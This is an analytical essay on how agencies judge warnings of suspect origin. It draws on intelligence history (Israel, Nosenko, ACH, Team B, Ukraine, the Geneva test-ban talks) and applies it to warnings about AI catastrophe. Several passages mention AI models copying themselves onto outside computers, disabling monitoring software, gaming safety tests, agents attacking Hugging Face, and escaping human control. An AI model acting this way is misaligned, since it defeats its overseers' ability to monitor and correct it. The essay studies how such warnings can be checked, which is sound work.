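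The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation the army set up a devil's advocate unit, whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its officers read the same reports as other analysts, build the case for a different conclusion and send it directly to senior officers and politicians, so an immediate superior can't bury it, as Siman-Tov's did. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

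The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report on what the unit did before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In a letter that December, the unit's head said he had written to all senior decision-makers on 21 and 26 September to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He also made the argument at two meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, largely because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

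The letter is one officer's account, written after the event, but he could hardly have invented the notes, because so many people received them. As reported, the notes gave no date and did not describe an invasion, so a reader who believed them might have prepared only for rocket fire. No published inquiry appears to credit them with changing a decision. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, and that senior officials held their view of Hamas as an article of faith. The unit could send a dissenting paper to all the key decision-makers, but apparently none of them had to respond to it.

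Better information than the unit's had also failed to reach a senior commander. Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. According to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, an internal army inquiry found that nobody had ever briefed the head of the operations division on it. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes another army inquiry, which found that officers had attributed signs of Hamas activity the night before the attack to the group's general worries.

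These inquiries reveal more about officers than about ministers. In March 2025, Michigan Public reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was refusing to allow a state commission to examine the country's leaders. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a later panel on the invasion plan could investigate only the military. Little is therefore known about how politicians interpreted the unit's two papers.

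The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had kept the main responsibility for warning of war from Gaza, although its work was counterterrorism. Its own inquiry recommended giving that responsibility to the military, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Agencies can easily neglect warnings that fall outside their main work, and few security agencies would consider AI accidents their main work.

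### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

Another Israeli, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as "V", argued against the prevailing view without being assigned to. Shortly before the attack, V emailed senior intelligence officers that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

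Laboratory experiments suggest that V should have had more influence than the official unit. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of her own in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much money to award in an injury case. Everyone privately favoured a low award. In some groups one member appeared to argue sincerely for a high award, and in others the experimenter had openly asked that member to play devil's advocate. Nemeth's team had scripted the messages, so the arguments were the same in both conditions.

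People who faced the sincere dissenter went on to list thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the view they already held. The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it would help if the advocate really believed the assigned position and everyone knew it. It didn't help, and only sincere dissent led people to think of more solutions to a management problem. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

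*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their preferred option. Devil's advocacy reduced this bias less than real disagreement did.

These experiments measured thoughts, solutions and searches for information, not whether people reached true beliefs. The participants were also equals, whereas V was a sergeant writing to officers. Lawfare describes surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border who raised concerns and say their seniors ignored them too. An argument may be more stimulating when it is sincere, but a senior officer may still not read it.

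Assigned advocates have an advantage that the experiments could not show. An officer whose job is to defend a report from a suspected enemy agent can do so more safely than one who defends it sincerely and may become a suspect too.

### How the case against Nosenko became impossible to refute

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, first gave the CIA information in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had not recruited Oswald during his years in the Soviet Union. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. David Murphy, who later wrote *What Stalin Knew*, was chief of the CIA's Soviet division at the time. Officers in the division, supported by the agency's counter-intelligence chief, James Angleton, decided that Nosenko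 was one of these false defectors. The CIA confined him for more than three years, much of that time in a specially built concrete cell.

The officers had some grounds for doubt, since Nosenko had lied about his rank and about a telegram recalling him to Moscow. But they fitted everything else into a theory that insiders called the "master plot" or "monster plot", in which the KGB was running a vast deception and had an agent inside the CIA to protect it. *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (Heuer, 1987), a study for the CIA's own journal, notes that Nosenko's information had led the FBI to espionage cases, which his supporters took as proof that he was genuine. Believers in the plot reasoned that the more valuable his information was, the larger the coming deception must be. When other Soviet sources supported his story, the believers began to suspect those sources as well.

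This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If good information from Nosenko would make it more likely that he was a plant, then worthless information must make it less likely. Officials can use the same rule to test their reasoning about an AI warning. If an officer treats a detailed technical warning as evidence of foreign involvement because an amateur couldn't have written it, the officer has to treat a vague, amateurish warning as evidence against foreign involvement.

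Heuer found five ways of judging whether Nosenko was genuine:

- **Motive:** did the KGB have a reason to send him?
- **Anomalies:** did his story contain contradictions?
- **Litmus test:** did it agree with information from a source already known to be reliable?
- **Cost:** would the KGB have given up what he revealed?
- **Prediction:** if the theory of a plot was right, what else should happen, and did it?

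Officers who used different tests reached opposite conclusions and largely ignored one another's arguments. Motive and anomalies are poor tests to start with because a rival nearly always has some motive, and most people's life stories contain contradictions, especially after years of hostile questioning. Tests based on what the rival would lose and on prediction are better because they can clear the source.

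The CIA's security office concluded in 1968 that Nosenko was genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. Heuer, who had once believed in the plot, came to agree, but Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's main case officer, argued until his death that Nosenko was a plant. It is unclear how many other Soviet sources the CIA lost through the same suspicion. The people consulted for an internal review, which the CIA released in 2019, disagreed, and the reviewers wrote that they had no time to study the question in depth.

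The obvious remedy is to have one group vet the source and another test the information. Ideally the second group should not know the source's name, because officers who know it tend to give the source and the information the same grade. In Tolkachev's case the CIA asked specialists about the content, but its managers then used the answer to judge the source. Separation can't help if nobody can check the content, which was part of the problem with Curveball. No experiment seems to have measured how much separating the two jobs helps.

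### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

*Remembering Richards J Heuer* recounts that in 1975 Heuer feared his position in the Nosenko dispute would block his promotion in the CIA's operations branch. A neighbour suggested that he join a group working on methods for political analysis, and there he developed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999) presented it to a wider audience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the errors about Iraqi weapons, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind.

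Suppose an employee of an AI company tells an agency that a model has copied itself onto outside computers, and officers suspect that a rival state is behind the message. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps, which would go roughly like this:

1. List the possible explanations. The employee may be sincere and right, or sincere and mistaken. The rival may have planted a false story, or planted a true one.
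2. List the evidence and arguments, including the analysts' own assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
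6. Ask how the result would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong or forged.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show the judgement to be mistaken.

| Evidence | Sincere and right | Sincere and mistaken | Planted and false | Planted and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gains if officials believe it | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
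| The rival's state media repeat it | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A search finds no foreign contact or payment | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| The company's logs show the copying | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

The fourth step removes the first two rows, which correspond to the charges of benefit and amplification. That alone would improve many arguments about AI warnings. The last column is also useful, because officers who consider only "genuine" and "planted" will tend to assume that a planted story is false, and may never look at the logs.

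Heuer warned analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they had no evidence for it, since a well-planned deception leaves little. He advised them to keep the possibility open until they had disproved it or a systematic search had found no evidence of it. Without the second condition, the rule would have let the officers who doubted Nosenko go on doubting him indefinitely.

A more serious weakness here is that ACH counts evidence against each explanation but ignores evidence in favour, so it favours explanations that predict very little. An officer who credits the rival with enough skill can say that it hid the payments and forged the logs. Every "conflicts" in the third column then becomes "fits", and "planted and false" scores as well as the true explanation. Under Bayes' rule, such vagueness counts against an explanation. Suppose one explanation makes each of four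 findings 90 per cent likely and a fifth 10 per cent likely, while another makes each of the five 50 per cent likely. If the two started out equally probable, the first is about twice as probable as the second after all five are observed, even though the strongest single finding counts against it.

#### What trials of the method found

For years, hardly anyone tested the CIA chapter's claim that ACH is "surprisingly effective". In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British analysts to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half of them had just trained in ACH and had to use it, while the rest could use any method they liked.

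The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 with ACH and 154 without. ACH users were much better at rating which facts were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only five ACH users followed the method's rule of relying only on evidence against a hypothesis. Three took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group, perhaps because the method has no step for it. An officer who made the same mistake when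 judging whether a warning was planted would ignore how common planted warnings are.

The tribe problem left out deception, since the captive had supposedly taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a task closer to real intelligence work. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was a gang's work, using reports from informants with different grades for reliability and credibility. Participants who used ACH made judgements no more consistent than those of participants who didn't. An older and much smaller trial, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that people's existing beliefs affected how they assessed new evidence. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH reduced the bias there only among people with no experience of analysis.

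Fifty analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and most of them were fairly new to the job. The experimenters also supplied the hypotheses, so the trials could not show whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helps people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss. That may be its main value when an AI warning is suspected of being an influence operation. The results do give agencies reason to be wary of ACH's scoring.

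Mandel and colleagues found a statistical method that worked better. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across the group, which cut the error by 61 per cent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Averaging would dilute a suspicion held by one officer, but not one shared by the whole office.

### Rival teams, written dissent and warning officers

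American agencies have tried competing assessments on a larger scale. In the mid-1970s critics thought the CIA had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up, and that its analysts were mirror-imaging by assuming Moscow wanted stability as Washington did. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let outside experts write rival assessments from the same secret information. Three panels, known together as Team B, covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims.

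The famous panel on strategic aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Some of the panel's predictions were badly wrong. It forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number the Soviet Union had. It also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, and wrote that this might mean they had deployed one in secret. People who believed Nosenko was part of a Soviet plot had treated missing evidence in much the same way.

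Pipes and his defenders replied, with some justification, that the CIA had neglected Soviet military doctrine. But the organisers had chosen people already known for a hard-line view of Moscow, and no third team argued that the CIA was too alarmed. A competing team gives the losing side of an argument a proper hearing only if it includes someone from that side. A Team B on AI made up entirely of people who warn about AI, or entirely of their critics, would have the same fault.

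A simpler method is to let an agency print its disagreement in the joint estimate. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme, and called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. It was right on both points, though it accepted much of what the other agencies wrote about chemical and biological weapons. The public version of the estimate left out the bureau's main objections, few members of Congress read the full text, and the United States invaded the following March.

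Written dissent therefore did not stop the war, but it let investigators establish afterwards who had been right and why. Written dissent also does not guarantee good judgement. The same bureau had called the 1983 Soviet war scare a propaganda campaign, a view that historians still dispute.

The United States also created a senior post, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, in the late 1970s, after its agencies had failed to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and other crises. This officer could draw attention to a danger even when the regional specialists disagreed. In July 1990 the holder of the post, Charles Allen, put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at about 60 per cent. On 1 August, the day before Iraq invaded, he warned that an attack was imminent. Many officials instead trusted Arab leaders' assurances that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Creating the post therefore did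 not ensure that officials would believe a correct and timely warning, even from a colleague with no foreign ties.

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post in 2011 because he thought every analyst should be responsible for warning. According to CIA's *Change and Continuity*, he appointed managers for all regions and subjects, each accountable for everything the agencies did on that topic. A manager with deep knowledge of Iran may well notice an unusual sign there before a general warning officer does. But a manager also has an established view to defend, and there may be nobody to report a danger that falls outside every region and existing subject.

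### What makes officials listen

Most of these reforms try to improve how officials receive warnings. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) study the exchange between people who warn and the officials they warn. They compare how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They argue that a warning's success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient, and they reject the usual explanation that officials simply lack the will to act.

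*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) adds that critics often confuse signs of a coming war with actual warnings. Someone who publishes alarming facts has not necessarily told any official what is likely to happen. Likewise, many AI researchers' papers describe worrying behaviour in a model without addressing anyone who could act on it.

The emphasis on relationships puts a warning of suspected foreign origin at a disadvantage. A Chinese scientist can write more clearly or choose a better moment, but can't easily earn the CIA's trust. The scientist's best hope may be to persuade an American colleague the CIA already trusts, who can check the argument and vouch for it.

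Rwanda also shows the limits of persuasion. In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force there, cabled New York about an informant who had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsis. Dallaire wrote that he couldn't rule out a trap, but he still wanted to seize the weapons. UN headquarters refused, mainly because it thought a raid would exceed his mandate, and kept refusing after one of Dallaire's officers had seen some of the weapons. The genocide began that April. Dallaire had sensibly treated the possibility of a trap as a reason to check, and his superiors' unwillingness to act mattered more than any doubt about the informant.

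### Which designs fit a suspected AI warning

Checking a warning's source separately from its content is the change most relevant to an AI warning that officers suspect is of foreign origin. Engineers can examine a claim about a model without knowing who made it, while counter-intelligence staff look for payments and instructions. The first step of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps for a similar reason, because it includes the possibility that a warning is both planted and true. Officers should also write down at the start what finding would clear the source, which those who believed Nosenko was a plant never did.

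An assigned advocate would be worth having if a suspect warning might otherwise have no defender. Israel's experience suggests that a senior official should also have to reply in writing, but this is a guess, since the requirement seems not to have been tested.

Israel's unit, Team B and the American warning officers dealt almost entirely with foreign governments and armed groups, and *Warning about War* covers only armed conflict. No one appears to have tested any of these designs on a technological accident. All of them are also meant for an agency that already has specialists and a settled view. An agency may have neither on AI catastrophe, in which case a devil's advocate would have no estimate to argue against.

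The incident-reporting system planned by the Super Intelligence Force should at least bring technical evidence to officials who can understand it. But the system is for AI companies, so a foreign scientist or an independent researcher, who is more likely to attract suspicion, would still need another way to reach those officials.

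## Warnings that can be checked without trusting the source

A foreign scientist who can't earn an agency's trust can try to give it something to test. For example, a Chinese engineer might send American officials instructions for making an American AI model copy itself onto another computer. If government engineers follow the instructions and the model copies itself, the officials will know it can do so, even if Chinese intelligence drafted the message.

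The agency can become suspicious again if any part of the test depends on the sender. It needs access to the model itself, not a version the sender prepared. Both sides must accept the method beforehand, or whoever dislikes the result will dispute the method. The sender must also be unable to fake the result. Few real warnings have met all these conditions.

### What allies could check before the invasion of Ukraine

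In autumn 2021, American and British intelligence agencies saw signs that Russia might invade Ukraine, and President Biden told his officials to share as much of the evidence as they safely could. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a *Guardian* reconstruction, draws on more than 100 interviews about what followed. Officials from several agencies checked each item for details that could expose a source, then gave it to allies and often to the public. One European official recalled getting classified briefings and reading the same information in *The New York Times* a few hours later.

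The disclosures were unusually specific. In December the American government released an assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government named an obscure former Ukrainian MP whom it said Russia wanted to install as prime minister, a claim many people found absurd. In February American officials said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for the evidence, the State Department's spokesman said he had just given it. Officials had declassified their conclusion without the evidence behind it, so nobody outside the government could check it.

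Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops gathering near Ukraine's border, so a government that distrusted the CIA could check for itself. The pictures fitted more than one explanation, though. French and German intelligence agencies accepted that the troops were there but thought Russia was bluffing to put pressure on Ukraine. France's ambassador in Kyiv said his government had the same information about the troops but differed in its "analysis of what was in Putin's head".

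The better evidence about Putin's plans came from secret sources, and the Americans often hid its origin. One European foreign minister remembered the message as "You have to take our word for it." The minister had believed the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 and said so to Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State. John Foreman, then Britain's defence attaché in Moscow, also blamed Iraq for the allies' reluctance.

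Iraq was only part of the reason European analysts doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine. They also thought the Russian force was far too small to cope with Ukrainian resistance. Moscow expected about 10 per cent of Ukrainians to resist, which would still have been 4 million people. The analysts were right that the plan would fail but wrong to conclude that Putin wouldn't try it, much as Handel's paradox predicts. The Americans and British correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

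Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, came closest to suspecting the warning itself. In November 2021 he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that Washington was using it to put pressure on Russia. He also suspected that Putin hoped to make Ukraine collapse through panic, without sending in soldiers. If so, anyone who repeated the warning was helping Putin.

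By 24 February the warnings had persuaded only some of the people who needed them. Polish officials accepted them in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about Russian troops in Belarus, a country Polish intelligence knew well. A few Ukrainian military intelligence officers had been renting safe houses since January, and the army's commander did what planning he could without permission. French and German officials accepted by the end that Russia might attack, but not that it would try to take Kyiv. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service flew into Kyiv the night before the invasion and needed Polish help to get out.

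Poland's change of mind suggests that evidence from a place the receiver knows well can persuade where briefings fail. Zelensky is a counter-example. In February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a report from a Chechen commander in Belarus that his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to the reconstruction, Zelensky saw this evidence and remained unconvinced. He had one less reason to doubt it because his own side had collected it, but he still thought a full invasion made no sense.

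### The Geneva conference of experts

Soviet and Western scientists, who had much more reason to distrust one another, made better progress in 1958. They met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work out how to detect violations of a possible nuclear test ban. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA's journal, describes the control network they agreed on. The network would detect pressure waves in air and water, collect radioactive debris, record seismic waves and pick up the radio signal from an explosion. It would need 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. Of the land posts, 15 to 20 would be in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff.

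The Soviet delegates tended to make detection sound easy, apparently because a simpler system would put fewer foreign observers on Soviet territory. When they presented optimistic figures for how far away a post could detect the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on records of more than 200 observations from real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

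The number of posts was harder to settle. The West wanted about 650 posts to monitor explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT), while the Soviets wanted 100. The Soviets suggested using existing seismic stations to make up the difference. The West refused because a government could easily falsify a station's records to make an explosion look like an earthquake. The two sides then designed the network for explosions of at least five kilotons, and the Soviets eventually accepted the number of posts the West proposed for it.

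The talks also gave the Americans a way to test their suspicion of Soviet deception. Many of their delegates arrived believing that Moscow wanted to keep testing in secret while a ban held back the West. A government with that plan should have welcomed an insensitive detection network, but the Soviets pressed for one that could detect very small explosions. Scoville writes that all the Western representatives who discussed the question changed their minds. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk getting caught cheating, and in 1961 it did resume testing openly. President Eisenhower thought the experts' conclusion mattered more because Soviet scientists had agreed to it.

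The agreement was weakest on underground explosions, for which the experts had relied on a single American test in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests and found that the seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as expected. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to visit many more sites to reduce the number of explosions that the planned network misidentified as earthquakes.

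The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records American officials discussing this at the end of December. They expected the Soviets to suspect their motives, and decided to show them the data before telling the press. They also had before them a proposal for joint underground tests with Britain and the Soviet Union, which would have let Soviet scientists collect their own data.

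Moscow resisted reopening the question for most of 1959, and when experts met again that winter they couldn't agree on the seismic evidence. The Americans seem to have reported their data honestly. But they alone had set off the explosions, and the result gave them a reason to demand more access to Soviet territory after the two sides had apparently resolved the matter. The governments kept arguing about inspections until 1963, when they settled for the partial test ban, which covered only explosions that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

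### Testing an AI model

A researcher who finds dangerous behaviour in an AI model can publish the exact model, instructions and settings, along with how often the behaviour occurs. An agency can then repeat the experiment, so a planted claim of this kind would be easy to expose. Suppose the researcher reports that a model disables its monitoring software in 10 per cent of runs. If the report were right, an agency that ran the experiment 50 times would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of never seeing this happen, so an agency that never saw it would have good reason to doubt the report.

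To test a warning about a model, an agency has to be able to run the model. American officials can test many Chinese models without asking anyone, because the developers let people download them. In September 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chinese officials can't do the same with the strongest American models, which run on their developers' computers, so they would have to send questions to a company that controls the answers. This makes it easier for American agencies to check a Chinese warning about a Chinese model than for Chinese agencies to check an American warning about an American model.

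The June 2026 framework for sharing models with the US government before release helps with access to the models but doesn't supply an agreed method for evaluating them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. For example, it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on safety tests is safe or has merely learned to do well on the tests. The Geneva scientists argued about how to recognise a nuclear explosion at a distance, but they knew what one looked like, while AI evaluators are still working out what to look for.

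Incidents provide a different kind of evidence because the victim often has records that the developer doesn't control. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Cotra, who works there, thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, though METR described its method but didn't publish the prompts or code it used. An incident entirely inside a company is harder to check because the company may hold all the records.

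Outside auditors are meant to help officials check warnings without trusting their source. The September accord between the White House and six technology companies covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it was voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. An official who already distrusts the companies may give little weight to auditors they have chosen.

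### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's work under several arrangements in 2026. METR (2026) assessed the company's Mythos 5.1 model before release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

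| METR's work | Evidence it used | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview; a few tests of its own | Could review and edit the text |
| Misalignment review, October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November | More than eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of what METR found most informative |

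METR saw far more in the last of these, and outsiders could check less of what it relied on. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the published calculation, in which scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. A sceptic with only the public numbers could reasonably believe there had been very little acceleration.

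Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, and the redactions also protect its commercial secrets. European governments faced a similar problem before the invasion of Ukraine, when the Americans withheld details to protect their sources. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and how much METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

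METR has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. However, after its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

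An outside evaluator helps only those people who trust the evaluator more than the company. A Chinese agency has little more reason to believe an American nonprofit than an American company. An American agency could avoid the problem by having its own staff read the redacted evidence and keep it secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence. Anthropic's reason for withholding it from the public would apply much less to Congress, as long as nobody leaked it to a competitor.

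### What a sacrifice can prove

When an agency can't test a warning, it can look at what the sender has given up. A sacrifice works as a costly signal if a sincere sender would make it to be believed but an insincere one would not. Suppose a researcher who fears a catastrophe would pay up to $1 million to be believed, while someone who only wants attention would pay up to $50,000. Both would give up $10,000, so that amount doesn't help the agency tell them apart, but only the first would give up $300,000.

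Even a perfect signal of sincerity has a limited effect, because sincere people can be wrong. An agency might put the danger at 5 per cent and think a company insider has an even chance of being sincere. As in the earlier example with an adversary, the insider's warning should then raise its estimate only to 7.7 per cent. If one in ten sincere people who warn would also resign, but only one in a hundred insincere ones, a warning with a resignation should raise the estimate to about 15 per cent. A sacrifice that no insincere person would make could raise it only to 19 per cent. This limit would be higher if people who had seen stronger evidence were also more willing to resign, which seems likely.

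Resignations like Jacob Coxon's are stronger evidence against a commercial motive than against foreign authorship, because a foreign state could secretly repay whatever the person lost. The person could respond to a charge of foreign authorship by giving investigators access to their bank records and correspondence, which would be far riskier for a paid agent than for an innocent person.

Companies can make sacrifices too. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Slowing could cost them a lot of revenue, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they slowed or whether they had other reasons. Opening a laboratory to inspectors may be a stronger signal, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff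 would get access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic kept the right to redact, which reduced its risk from granting access and so made the access a weaker signal.

### Admission or advertisement

A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interests. American courts sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a damaging admission on the theory that people rarely make one unless they believe it. But a company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, so an executive can be frightened of a product and still profit from saying so.

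The details of a company's warning can help distinguish it from advertising. "Our model can find flaws in any bank's software" would impress some customers, but "our model ignored our instructions and we didn't notice for a week" would worry nearly all of them. A company that was only advertising would probably publish many statements like the first and as few as possible like the second.

Anthropic's August risk report doesn't fit either reading well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. A company trying to impress investors would presumably have published the more dramatic wording. But the cautious wording also made it easier for Anthropic to maintain that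 it had not reached its own warning threshold, so it wasn't clearly an admission either. An agency that could see the underlying data wouldn't need to guess the company's motive.

### Models that don't exist yet

The main warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet, so nobody can test them. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but their successors could still pose a high risk. Cotra argues that it is hard to say confidently how large the danger could become even a few months ahead, because AI might start improving itself rapidly. Satellite pictures had a similar limit in 2022, since they showed an army in position but not what Putin would order it to do.

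Officials can still test the steps that are supposed to lead to catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research should be able to say what the next models will do, by what date, and which results would count against the warning. An agency can record these predictions and check them as each model appears. Whoever sent the warning, officials should take it more seriously if the acceleration that METR reported continues through 2027, and less seriously if progress falls back to its earlier rate. They will still have to decide on precautions before the last step, because there may be no conclusive test of whether a future system can escape human control until one does.
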